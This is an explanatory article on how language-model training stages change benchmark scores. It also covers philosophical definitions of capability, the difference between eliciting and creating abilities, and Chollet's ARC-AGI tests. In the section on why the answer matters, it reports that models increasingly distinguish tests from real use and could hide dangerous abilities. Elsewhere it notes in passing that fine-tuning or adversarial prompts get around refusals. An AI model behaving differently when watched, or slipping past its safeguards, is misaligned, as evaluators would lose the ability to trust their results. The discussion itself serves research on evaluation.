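# General capability and task-specific skill in AI systems

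## How language models are trained and tested

A language model is a computer program that predicts text. Chatbots and coding assistants run on such models. Developers train a model in stages, first on a huge quantity of general text and then on narrower material, and track its progress with tests. A test score can rise for several reasons. The model may have gained general capability, meaning whatever makes a model do well, or learn quickly, across many different tasks. It may have gained a skill, meaning reliable success on one specified kind of task. Or it may already have had the ability and only now begun to show it. Researchers disagree about how often each of these happens, and understanding their disagreement requires a rough idea of what training does to a model.

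### Probabilities and sampling

A language model processes text as tokens, which are pieces about as long as a short word. Given the text so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software generates text by drawing one token at random according to those probabilities, adding it to the text and running the model again. The same prompt can therefore lead to different answers. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is, and values below 1 favour the likelier tokens more strongly.

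Probabilities for single tokens multiply into probabilities for whole answers. If $x$ is the prompt and $y$ is an answer made of the tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, then

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

The model's chance of getting a question $x$ right is the sum of $P(y \mid x)$ over all the answers $y$ that count as correct. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) describes reinforcement learning as reshaping the probabilities of complete answers.

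Small changes in a model's error rate per token can greatly change how often it completes a long task. If a worked solution is 100 tokens long and the model has a 1% chance at each token of making an error that ruins the result, it will finish without such an error about 37% of the time. If that chance falls to 0.1%, it will do so about 90% of the time. This calculation is too simple, because real models sometimes catch their own mistakes, but the direction is right. A big jump in success is therefore weak evidence, on its own, of a big change inside the model.

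### The stages of training

An invented question will help show what each stage does. If a shop has 17 boxes of 24 pencils and sells 59 pencils, how many are left? The answer is 349.

The first stage is pretraining. The training software runs the model over a very large collection of text and adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that each token that actually came next becomes more probable. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) states the objective formally as maximizing the sum of $\log P(x_t \mid x_{<t})$ over the tokens of a text, averaged over the collection. The result is a base model. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, released the data and intermediate versions for a family of models, which makes them unusually easy to inspect. They pretrained the models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens from sources including web pages, academic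 papers and code. The larger model, with 32 billion parameters, took about 56 days to train, of which about 47 went to training the base model.

Given the pencil question, a base model may well continue with another word problem, such as "A farmer has 12 crates of 30 eggs..." Word problems often come in worksheets, where the text most likely to follow one problem is the next problem. Early commercial models behaved this way. Fortune (2022) reported that GPT-3, a base model from OpenAI, might respond to a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old by writing more phrases of the same sort. Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, explained in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that GPT-3 was guessing at a pattern, as if the request were text on a random webpage.

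A base model can produce the correct answer to a question and still be useless for answering questions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) compares how two models continued the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Llama 3.1 405B named George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an online gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which had gone through the later stages of training, also named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped.

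Post-training covers everything after pretraining, and it usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The data are prompts paired with example responses, written by people or, very often now, by other models. The objective is still to predict the next token, but only the tokens in the response count. *Rufus-Air* (2026) describes SFT on 9.01 million examples with 44.5 billion tokens, of which 27 billion count towards the objective after the developers mask out user messages, system instructions and tool output. After SFT, the model tries to answer the pencil question. It may write that 17 × 24 = 408 and 408 − 59 = 349, or it may get 398 for the multiplication and end at 339. We assume here that it is right in 40 out of 100 attempts.

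Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model using comparisons between responses rather than examples to copy. People rank several responses to the same prompt. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those rankings, and then adjust the language model to make responses with high predicted scores more probable, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Lambert points out that the rankings apply to whole responses and also carry information about what to avoid, which a set of good examples does not. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) reports that raters preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with SFT and RLHF to the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. On the pencil question, RLHF would probably produce clearer and friendlier answers, but there is no particular reason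 to expect many more correct ones, since the reward model is trained to predict people's preferences rather than to do arithmetic.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program judges the model's answers, whereas preference tuning uses a learned reward model (Verma, *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, 2026). The training problems must therefore have answers that a program can check, such as sums with a known result or code that must pass a set of tests. According to *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), the developers chose RLVR because every training problem had an unambiguous automatic check, so they did not need a reward model whose errors might swamp the useful signal.

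The Chinese company DeepSeek described one influential version in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For each question, the model produces 16 answers, and the program rewards those that are correct and, less importantly, those that follow the required layout. To compare each answer with its group, the training method subtracts the group's average reward from the answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose 6 of 16 answers to the pencil question are right and get a reward of 1, while the rest get 0. The average is 0.375 and the standard deviation about 0.48, so each right answer gets a weight of about +1.29 and each wrong one about −0.77. Training then makes the tokens of the right answers more probable and those of the wrong answers less probable. If all 16 answers are wrong, they all get the same reward, and the model learns nothing about arithmetic from that question.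 After many rounds on many similar problems, the model might get the pencil question right 90 times in 100.

The stages and their order vary. *Rufus-Air* has eight stages, ending with RLHF, which comes after reinforcement learning on reasoning, coding, instruction-following and tool use. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by applying RLVR directly to the base model, without SFT.

### Benchmarks and single-attempt scores

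A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a rule for marking them. A common one is the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school pupils. Its answers are whole numbers, which makes them easy to check. The usual measure is the single-attempt score, which is the chance that one sampled answer is correct, averaged over the questions. Another measure, pass@k, counts a question as solved if any of k sampled answers is correct. During RLVR, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's single-attempt score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

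A language model's answers are sampled at random, so its test scores vary between runs. Ettinger and colleagues sampled 32 answers to every AIME question and averaged the results. They also repeated whole tests to measure how much the scores varied. The typical standard deviation was about 1.5 points on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and about 0.2 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test across 57 subjects. A one-point gain could therefore easily be luck on GPQA, but probably not on MMLU.

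Their scores for the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model show that the later training stages have uneven effects. "Preference tuning" here means training on pairs of better and worse responses, a method related to RLHF that needs no reward model. The last column gives the scores after continuing RLVR for about three times as many steps.

| Test | After SFT | After preference tuning | After RLVR | After longer RLVR |
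|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| IFBench (following precise instructions) | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
| MMLU (knowledge across subjects) | 85.3 | 85.2 | 85.4 | 86.4 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (quality of chat responses) | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |

The extra RLVR raised the model's score by 20 points on following precise instructions and by one point on MMLU, while its chat quality score fell by five. That looks more like improvement in particular skills than general improvement. The evidence isn't conclusive, though, because MMLU depends heavily on stored facts, and practice at mathematics would teach a model few of those even if it made the model much better at reasoning.

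### Which change added the ability

On the pencil question, the invented model went from roughly 0 correct answers in 100 to 40 after SFT, and then to 90 after RLVR. The gain after each stage may not be due to that stage alone.

But suppose someone had given the base model three solved word problems before the question. The most likely continuation would then be a solution, and perhaps 35 of 100 would be right. In that case, SFT added the habit of answering but hardly any arithmetic. The second jump is harder to classify. The model already reached 349 in four attempts out of ten, so RLVR increased how often it produced an answer it could already reach. On the other hand, a pupil who went from 40% to 90% on problems like this would get credit for having learned something. Neither score measures whether the practice helped with fractions or anything else outside word problems.

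Clay and colleagues ran a similar, real experiment with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that had already been through post-training, and a single problem from the 2025 AIME. Before further training, the model solved the problem in 3.9% of 128 attempts. Reinforcement learning on that problem, with a reward only for the correct final answer, raised the rate to 10.2%. With partial credit for correct steps, it reached 92.2%. This is one problem, with rewards built specially for it, so we can't generalize from it to mathematics as a whole. But the model's low starting rate did not determine how much training could improve it.

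OpenAI argued in 2022 that its post-training "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had, because the procedure used less than 2% of the computing power and data of pretraining and so could not have taught the model much. That argument is open to doubt, since a narrow skill may need very little data. The quantities have also changed. Lambert puts the reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1 at about 5% of the total computing power and says that the share is growing across the field. He has long described post-training as drawing out a base model's potential, but he now expects that description to hold only for lighter post-training recipes.

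Base models are now trained on practice problems even before post-training. Ettinger and colleagues gave theirs an extra 100 billion tokens rich in mathematics and coding problems, with instructions and worked reasoning mixed in. This was less than 2% of the amount of data used in earlier training. In the smaller model, with 7 billion parameters, the average score on mathematics tests rose from 23.5 to 59.8, while the score for open-ended question answering rose by about three points. So when a researcher finds that a base model "already had" some mathematical ability, the model may have learned it from exercises late in its base training.

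### Why the answer matters

The same past scores support different forecasts of AI progress, depending on what post-training does to a model. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) find in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that improvements increasingly come from post-training, and they consider anything from a plateau to a sharp acceleration plausible by 2030. If post-training only brings out what pretraining put in, its gains should run out unless base models keep improving. If it builds skills one at a time, progress should be fastest where developers can write plenty of checkable problems and may be much slower elsewhere. If it raises general capability, training on mathematics should also help with work that nobody trained the model to do.

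The worry in testing for dangerous abilities is a false negative. An examiner who gave the base model only the pencil question would wrongly conclude that it could not do arithmetic, when it could do so after seeing three solved examples. Making the same mistake about a model's ability to help build a biological weapon would be far more serious. If a better prompt or a little fine-tuning could bring out the ability, a model's failure on the test offers little reassurance. The result is more reassuring if the ability would take long and expensive training to create. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices. They also warn that models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use, so testing before release could miss a dangerous ability.

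A twenty-point gain on a benchmark may mean that the model is better at many things, that it has practised questions like those on the test, or merely that it now puts its answer where the marking program looks for it. Ettinger and colleagues point to earlier work in which correcting the template around the prompt raised the score more than reinforcement learning did.

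## What it means for a model to have a capability

If a model gets a question wrong under one prompt and right under another, its parameters are the same both times, so it would be odd to say that it gained an ability in between. Cognitive scientists distinguish between performance and competence. Performance is what the model does under particular conditions, such as a given prompt, temperature and grading program. Competence is the model's underlying ability, which stays the same when those conditions change. A benchmark score measures performance, but a claim about capability is about competence, which an evaluator can only infer.

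Skill and general capability are both forms of competence, but they differ in breadth. A model that reliably solves pencil questions has a skill, but we can't infer much from that about how it would do at chess or Welsh. Knowledge is information stored in the model's parameters, which the model may be unable to use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) gives the example of a retired ski instructor who can no longer get down a slope but arguably still knows how to ski and can teach it. Similarly, a model might state the rules of long multiplication correctly and then get 17 × 24 wrong. Propensity is how often a model attempts something when it has the chance. A chatbot that refuses every ordinary request for hate speech has a low propensity to write it, but may still be able to.

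### Harding and Sharadin's analysis

The philosophers Harding and Sharadin propose a definition of capability for language models in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024). On their account, a model can do X if, under some background conditions, it reliably succeeds at X whenever it "tries" to do X. They use "model" to mean only the function that scores the possible next tokens, and they count the prompt, the temperature and any output filter as background conditions. Fine-tuning therefore produces a different model, but changing the prompt does not.

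A model is trying to do X, in this sense, if "it is doing X" explains its output better than rival descriptions do. This requires no will or intention. A good explanation predicts what the model would output if the circumstances were slightly different. Suppose a model answers 57 to "What is 23 + 34?" If it is adding, its answer should change when 23 becomes 24, and stay the same when the question asks for "the sum of 23 and 34". If the prompt had begun with an instruction to output 57 whatever the question, the answer would stay at 57 when 23 became 24, and "repeating the requested number" would be the better explanation. A model that answers 58, and then 59 when 23 becomes 24, is still trying to add, even though both answers are wrong.

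Harding and Sharadin would test a model for a capability by asking it many questions under several sets of conditions, discarding the answers that were not attempts, and measuring how reliably the rest succeed. Its results under the best set of conditions determine whether it has the capability. They accept evidence from inside the model as well as from its behaviour, since different computations can produce the same outputs. Benchmarks are also evidence, but they can't be part of the definition of a capability, because nobody has built a benchmark for most of the things a model might do.

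### Testing the argument

Harding and Sharadin start from the premise that one success is not enough to show a capability. They imagine a program, UNIFORM, that picks every token at random. It could in principle print the right answer to anything, yet hardly anyone would say that it can do arithmetic. The philosopher Anthony Kenny made the same point about people, with the example of a hopeless darts player who hits the bullseye once in his life. The point is hard to deny, but it leaves open what success rate is high enough. Harding and Sharadin let the threshold vary, so that for hate speech a single instance might be a concern. This seems to confuse how much an output matters with whether the model has the capability. One racist output in a million may be a serious matter for the company running the chatbot, but its seriousness is no evidence of what the model can do reliably.

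The next premise is that a failure does not show that a capability is missing. A good golfer who misses an easy putt can still sink putts like it. This is a counterexample to the simplest conditional analysis, on which people can do something if and only if they would do it if they tried. Harding and Sharadin avoid the problem by requiring reliable success rather than success every time. Much evidence from language models supports the premise. Worked examples in the prompt, other sampling methods and different ways of splitting text into tokens have all raised scores without changing the parameters. However, some of what produced the higher scores may have been in the prompt rather than the parameters.

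Harding and Sharadin also hold that accidental success is not evidence of a capability. BERT, an early language model, scored well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another. Much of its success came from three crude rules, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premise, and its score fell on examples built to break those rules. The line between a crude rule and a real ability is not sharp, and Harding and Sharadin accept that a shortcut that always worked would be one way of having the ability.

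Harding and Sharadin conclude that a definition of capability must include the condition that the model tries to do the task. Otherwise, a prompt that contained the answer would be enough to give a model the capability. This conclusion is less secure than its premises, because an evaluator could expose most accidental successes by changing the numbers in the questions, without any mention of trying. The condition is useful for handling refusals, since a chatbot that declines to write hate speech has not failed at writing it. Harding and Sharadin argue that, for most capabilities, RLHF changes how often a model tries without changing how well it does when it tries. They point out that a little further fine-tuning undoes the refusals and that adversarial prompts get around them.

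But the condition also raises an old problem, which the philosopher Keith Lehrer illustrated with a man who has a pathological aversion to red sweets. The man would take one if he chose to, but he is unable to choose to, so it seems wrong to say that he can. If RLHF worked so well that no prompt could get hate speech out of a model, the model would be in the same position, and Harding and Sharadin admit that we would want to say it had lost the ability. Some philosophers instead treat an ability as a disposition to succeed when trying, much as fragility is a disposition to break when struck. *Dispositional accounts of abilities* (Vetter and Jaster, 2017) shows that this approach has some of the same problems.

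To fix this, Harding and Sharadin suggest requiring that some action leading to X be practically available to the model, and measuring availability by the probability the model gives to outputs of that kind. This works better for language models than for people, because researchers can measure a model's probabilities. It also makes capability a matter of degree, so someone has to decide how low the probability can be before the action no longer counts as available.

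An evaluator who scores a model only on the questions it attempted should also report how many answers counted as attempts, because a model that produced gibberish on 95 questions and correct sums on five would get a perfect score. A model that is right 40% of the time will often change its answer even when the prompt stays the same, so a test of whether the model is trying has to compare distributions of answers rather than single answers.

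### Four hard cases

A base model can get the right answer to an arithmetic problem but format it wrongly. For example, it might write "so 349 pencils are left" and go on to a question about eggs, when the marking program reads only what is inside a box. The marking is at fault here, because the model can do the arithmetic, and solved examples could get it to put the answer in the box. Harding and Sharadin mention a real case, in which GPT-4 seemed to get worse at a coding task between versions because of a superficial change in how it laid out its code. However, if another program depends on the boxed answer, answering in the box is a skill in its own right, and the model lacks it until someone supplies the examples or the training.

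In the reverse case, a model has memorised a test and scores highly, possibly without the ability the test is meant to measure. If the pencil question is changed from 17 boxes to 19, the right answer becomes 397, and a model that still answers 349 was recalling the answer. Researchers evaluating GPT-4's causal reasoning found that it had largely memorised a well-known set of cause-and-effect pairs. Such a model has knowledge, and it would do well in a job where the same questions always came up. Harding and Sharadin compare it to an auctioneer's expert who can spot forged vases only because he has seen every vase before. In practice, memorisation comes in degrees. A model that can handle new numbers but not new wording has learned something between an answer and a method, and there is no agreed standard for how much rewording it must handle to count as having learned the method.

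A model that succeeds once in ten thousand samples does not have a skill in the ordinary sense. Whether a rare success means anything depends on how likely it was by chance. AIME answers run from 0 to 999, so guessing is right once in a thousand tries on average, and a model that is right once in ten thousand does worse than guessing. If the task is to write a hundred-line program that passes a set of tests, the same success rate is far better than chance.

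It is tempting to say that a model can produce anything to which it gives a probability above zero. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, reject this as too weak, because language models give nonzero probability to a great many token sequences. Even UNIFORM, with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, would produce any particular 100-token answer with a probability of one in $10^{500}$. They ask instead what a model can produce with a realistic amount of sampling. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ independent attempts is

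$$1 - (1 - p)^k.$$

If $p$ is one in ten thousand, the chance of at least one success is about 1% in 100 attempts, 63% in 10,000 and 95% in 30,000. So a patient user with an automatic checker can get the program almost every time, but a user who has to test each attempt by hand or in a laboratory can't. It's debatable whether the success belongs to the model or to the model and the checker together. Harding and Sharadin treat the sampling method as a background condition, but they say that sufficiently complex machinery around a model amounts to a new model.

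The last case is a model that never solves a certain kind of problem, then solves 90% of new ones after training on a thousand examples. Harding and Sharadin count the fine-tuned model as a different model, so strictly, this result shows that the new model has the ability but not whether the old one did. They add that if the fine-tuning took very little computing power, this is indirect evidence that the old model already had the ability. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026), which fine-tuned language models to recall the identifiers of terms in a medical vocabulary, gives this some support. The best predictor of how fast a model learned an identifier was whether the pretrained model already held it but could not reliably produce it when always choosing the most likely token.

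Learning speed is only a clue to whether a model already had an ability, and its score before training is not even a clue. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that the score can be the same whether the ability is hidden or missing. They propose measuring the generalizable information that a model absorbs from its training data, which they call excess description length (EDL).

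### How much help an evaluator may give

The definition allows any background conditions, so its results depend on what an evaluator may include in them. Harding and Sharadin can rule out a prompt that contains the answer, because a model that copies the answer is not trying to work it out. A prompt that contains the method is harder for them to rule out. Suppose a prompt introduces an invented operation, $a \oplus b = 3a - b$, and asks for $5 \oplus 2$. The model answers 13. Its answers change with the numbers but not with the wording, so it passes the test for trying. The definition then implies that the model could do this operation before anyone had invented it. It seems more natural to say that the model could already follow a stated rule and do simple arithmetic, and that the prompt supplied the rule.

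The same problem arises with prompts that include solved examples. Harding and Sharadin see these examples as getting the model to try, which fits the three solved problems before the pencil question. But three examples in a secret code may be the model's only source for the code. The two prompts look alike, and either would raise the score from zero.

Beverley, Limbaugh and colleagues (2024), in *Capabilities*, define a capability as a disposition whose realization some organism has, or once had, an interest in, and they hold that a disposition begins or ends only when its bearer changes physically. For example, a working Betamax player can still play Betamax tapes even if nobody wants it to. By this standard, a prompt can't create a capability in a model, because it doesn't change the parameters. But fine-tuning changes the parameters whether it teaches arithmetic or only teaches the model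 to put its answer in a box, so we can't use this criterion to distinguish the two, which is where we most need one.

A better test would include a control. The evaluator could train a second model that plainly lacks the ability, such as a network of the same design with no pretraining, on the same thousand examples. If it also reaches 90%, the examples were enough to teach the skill. If it stays at zero, the first model's success depended partly on something it had before it was trained on the examples.

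### Elicitation, creation and the budget

Elicitation means making a model show an ability it already has, while capability creation means giving it one it lacked. To make the difference testable, Li and Liu define a model's accessible support as the behaviours it can produce in practice within a stated budget of sampling, search and training. They count post-training as elicitation if it makes those behaviours more frequent, and as creation if it adds new behaviours to the set.

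Whether training created a capability or elicited it then depends on the evaluator's budget. Suppose RLVR takes the model that succeeds once in ten thousand attempts to a success rate of 90%. With a budget of 100 samples, the model had a 1% chance of succeeding at least once before training, so RLVR counts as creating the capability. With a budget of 30,000 samples, that chance was already 95%, so the same training run counts as elicitation. Similarly, in the thousand-example case, the model already had the ability if the evaluator's budget allows 5,000 training examples, but not if the evaluator may only write prompts. The budget must also be smaller than the training run being judged, because otherwise any successful run would count as elicitation by definition.

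In *The Paradoxes of Time Travel*, David Lewis (1976) argued that saying something can happen means that it is compatible with certain facts, and that context determines which facts. Unlike an ape, Lewis could speak Finnish, given the facts about his larynx and nervous system, but not if we also consider that he had never learned it. Similarly, a pretrained model has what it needs to learn many tasks, but it may not have been trained to do them.

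However, compatibility is too weak a condition, for much the same reason that a nonzero probability is. In *Concluding Notes on “The Paradoxes of Time Travel”*, Brian Garrett (2026) objects that his speaking Finnish is logically compatible with Donald Trump's being president, but that it would be absurd to infer that he can speak it relative to that fact. Besides the facts to hold fixed, a budget has to list the help that the evaluator will supply and the success rate that the model must reach with that help.

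A deeper worry is that this makes capability arbitrary. Garrett reports James Van Cleve's complaint that, on Lewis's view, there is no answer to whether a man menaced by a crocodile can escape, since he can relative to some facts and can't relative to others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a similar doubt, that what a person is able to do should not depend on the speaker's interests. For language models the worry is less serious than it sounds. How often a model succeeds with 100 samples, or 30,000, or after a thousand training examples, depends on the model and the procedure, not on anyone's interests. People's purposes affect only how much sampling or training they allow when deciding whether to call the model "capable". An evaluator who wants to know whether criminals could misuse a model should allow as much as criminals can afford. A company choosing software for its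 help desk may care only about the first answer.

Setting a training budget, however large, doesn't explain why a thousand examples were enough. The model may already have had the skill in a form that no prompt could reach, or it may have lacked the skill and learned it quickly, as an Estonian speaker might learn Finnish. The control experiment, which uses a network without pretraining, can't separate these explanations because that network lacks both any hidden skill and whatever makes a pretrained model quick to learn.

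## General capability as the speed of learning new skills

On one influential account, a system's general capability is how efficiently it learns to do things it can't yet do. An Estonian who knows no Finnish may still learn it faster than most people would, and general capability is a similar advantage across many tasks. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) gives the best-known version of this account. Chollet, then a researcher at Google, was criticizing how his own field measured progress.

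### How developers can buy a skill

At the time, AI companies often presented victories at difficult games as steps towards general intelligence. Chollet objected that developers can get a high score at almost any single task without general intelligence, either by building in knowledge of the task or by supplying more training data. IBM's Deep Blue used built-in knowledge of chess to beat the world champion in 1997, but neither the program nor what its engineers had learned was much use outside similar board games. OpenAI Five, a system for the video game Dota 2, trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. Once the public could play against it, players who were not champions took only days to find ways to beat it reliably. It also played only a restricted version of the game, with 16 of the more than 100 characters.

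Chollet extends the point with an imaginary lookup table that stores situations with good responses and treats each new situation like the most similar stored one. With enough entries, it could play any given video game well but would still be useless at a new one.

Skill at a task is much better evidence of general capability in people than in machines. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong player must have learned it, and whatever ability let them learn it probably helps them learn other things. We can't infer the same about a machine if its makers wrote the skill into it or trained it on more games than anyone could play in a lifetime.

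This argument shows that one high score doesn't establish general capability. Scores may still be informative, because strong results on one test may in practice go with strong results on others. Chollet's argument has held up better than his description of the technology. He thought the neural networks of 2019 were conceptually similar to the lookup table, though he allowed that later methods might generalize further. It is hard to describe a language model as similar to a lookup table when it can apply an invented operation after reading its definition once.

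### The definition and the formula

Chollet defines a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires skill over a set of tasks, given its priors, its experience and the tasks' generalization difficulty.

The scope is the set of tasks that count. Chollet thinks a scope is necessary because no learner is good at everything. For example, people are very good at finding a short route through a handful of points on a map, but they do worse than a very simple rule at finding the longest route. Chollet chooses tasks that matter to humans as his scope and acknowledges that this is a choice.

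Priors are the relevant information a system has before it starts on a task. Experience is the relevant information it receives during training, counting only what is new to it. If a fast learner gets everything it needs from the first ten examples, the next ninety add nothing to its experience, but all ninety count for a slow learner that still needs them.

Generalization difficulty measures how much a good solution differs from the simplest program that fits the training examples. Suppose the examples are two points on a line, −0.75 labelled "false" and 0.15 labelled "true". The rule "true if above zero" fits both. If the next point is −0.1 and its label is "true", that rule fails. A longer program that stores the old points and copies the label of the nearest one gets it right. A task where the simplest rule keeps working has no generalization difficulty, and Chollet gives no credit for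 learning it.

He expresses these quantities using algorithmic complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. If the shortest adequate solution to a task is 1,000 bits long, and the system starts with information that would save 700 of them, its priors for that task are 0.7. In slightly simplified notation, the intelligence of a system is

$$I = \operatorname*{Avg}_{T}\left[\omega_T\,\theta_T \sum_{C} p_C\,\frac{G_{T,C}}{P_T + E_{T,C}}\right].$$

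Here $C$ is a course of training that gets the system to an adequate level of skill, $\theta_T$, on task $T$, and $p_C$ is the probability of that course. For each course, the formula divides the generalization difficulty $G$ by the sum of priors $P$ and experience $E$, then adds up the results, weighted by probability. It multiplies this sum by the skill level and by the value $\omega_T$ we place on the task, and averages over all the tasks in the scope. So a system scores high if it reliably learns valuable things that require generalization, and does so from little information.

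Suppose two models learn to do sums in an invented notation. Model A needs 50 solved examples to reach 90% accuracy on new sums, and Model B needs 200. They would get the same score on a benchmark. If they started with equally useful knowledge, A is the more efficient learner. But suppose A's pretraining text included a manual for a closely related notation, while B's included nothing similar. The figures might then be as follows.

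| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Solved examples needed | 50 | 200 |
| Priors | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Experience | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Generalization difficulty | 0.18 | 0.48 |
| Difficulty divided by priors plus experience | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The difficulty is lower for A because Chollet's formula accounts for what the system knew at the start, and A already had most of the solution. Under the formula, B is four times as intelligent as A on this task, even though it needed four times as many examples.

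For a language model, it isn't obvious whether the learner is the pretrained model or the untrained network. The trillions of tokens of pretraining count as priors in the first case and as experience in the second. Chollet's formula adds priors to experience, so whatever was relevant in those tokens counts against the model either way, while irrelevant knowledge, such as knowledge of Welsh when the task is a grid puzzle, has almost no effect. When people say that a pretrained model learns quickly, they usually mean that it needs few further examples to learn a new skill. That measure is probably more useful for predicting what a particular model will be able to do next month, while Chollet's is better for comparing designs.

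### How the ARC-AGI tests apply the idea

Chollet published the definition along with a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. A typical task shows about three pairs of coloured grids. A rule turns the first grid in each pair into the second, for example by completing a symmetrical pattern or by moving one shape until it touches another. The test-taker must work out the rule and draw the right output for a new grid, cell by cell. Every task has its own rule, and everyone gets the same few examples, which limits how much experience test-takers have with each rule.

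To limit priors, the tasks assume only "core knowledge", the basic notions of objects, goals, small numbers and simple geometry that some psychologists believe people are born with. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* explains that questions in English would disadvantage any system not trained on much English text and any person who didn't know the language. Chollet and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop set up ARC Prize, the foundation that now runs the tests.

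In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation describes the early attempts. The winning program in the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the hidden tasks by brute force, trying combinations of operations that its programmers had written by hand. By Chollet's standard, much of the credit belongs to the programmers. Progress was slow until 2024, when test-time training raised the leading scores above 50%. This method adjusts a model's parameters on the few examples in each task before the model answers. *ARC-AGI-3* gives the best score as 53.5%, while *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) lists 55.5%, for the team MindsAI.

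In December 2024 ARC Prize announced a much higher score for o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI. It solved 75.7% of a hidden set of ARC-AGI-1 tasks within the test's spending limit, and 87.5% when it used about 172 times as much computing power. OpenAI had trained the tested version on three quarters of the public training tasks. The rules allowed this, since Chollet had designed the test on the assumption that everyone could study the training set, and the hidden tasks were different. But he had also said he didn't expect such practice to help people, who can mostly solve the tasks without preparation. If the practice helped o3, part of the score came from experience that a human newcomer doesn't need. ARC Prize had not tested a version without the practice when it announced the result, so nobody outside OpenAI could tell how much difference it made. The score is good evidence that o3 could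 work out new rules in a familiar kind of puzzle, but weaker evidence about how it would do on an unfamiliar kind.

ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. It kept the grids but combined several rules in each task, so people needed about 300 seconds on average instead of 30. A team from Nvidia trained a small model on many artificial puzzles and won that year's competition with a score of 24%. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that this score cost $0.20 per task. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a year later the winning score on the private tasks was 91.25%, and four teams passed the 85% needed for the grand prize.

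ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, consists of simple video games with no instructions. The model sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and has to find out what its handful of possible actions do and what counts as winning. The model's score depends on how many actions it takes, which is closer to the 2019 definition than a percentage of solved puzzles. Chollet suggested in 2019 that an interactive test, scored by how much feedback the test-taker needed, would be a more direct measure. For each level, the foundation divides a typical successful person's number of actions by the model's number and squares the result, so a model that takes ten times as many actions gets 1%. Later levels count for more, and thinking between moves does not affect the score.

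The foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games. Ten members of the public tried each game, and a game qualified if at least two of them finished it. The 100% figure therefore means that at least some people can solve each game, not that a typical person can solve them all. The standard for each level likewise comes only from people who completed it.

When the test came out, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had the best score among the leading models, 0.50%. By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the standard harness lets a model carry forward whatever notes it chooses to keep, while the "provider adapter" also preserves the model's reasoning from one move to the next. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median tested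 human on 96% of levels. The model wrote down each game's mechanics as logical rules, in a shorthand it had made up, and used those rules to plan. Faisal gives the later scores in this table.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

The parameters are the same in both columns, so the gap is a difference in performance under different conditions. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already described the same effect in GPT-5.6, whose score tripled when the harness retained its reasoning and compressed long histories instead of dropping them. With these changes, GPT-5.6 solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first.

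ARC Prize has reason to be wary of special harnesses. When researchers built one after studying a few of the public games, it raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. The gain seems to come from the researchers' knowledge of the games rather than the model's ability to learn. Letting a model remember its own reasoning is different, because this gives it no information about the games, and the people in the comparison could remember their reasoning too. The adapter scores therefore seem fairer for judging how fast these models learn.

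### Objections to the definition and the tests

Some critics object that the choice of priors favours humans. The tests assume notions that people supposedly have from birth, while a network that has only processed text has to acquire them some other way. Chollet accepts this bias. He thinks measuring intelligence requires choosing a scope, and that human tasks are the only scope we can meaningfully assess. He also concedes that psychologists haven't settled what the innate priors are and that his puzzles may not capture them well. His defence is fair as long as nobody takes a low score to mean a lack of intelligence in some wider sense.

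He says that systems with more extensive priors than the test assumes shouldn't take it, because they could use knowledge instead of learning. A model pretrained on trillions of tokens may well have read about grid puzzles, video games and strategies for both, so the rule, strictly applied, would exclude nearly every system on the leaderboard.

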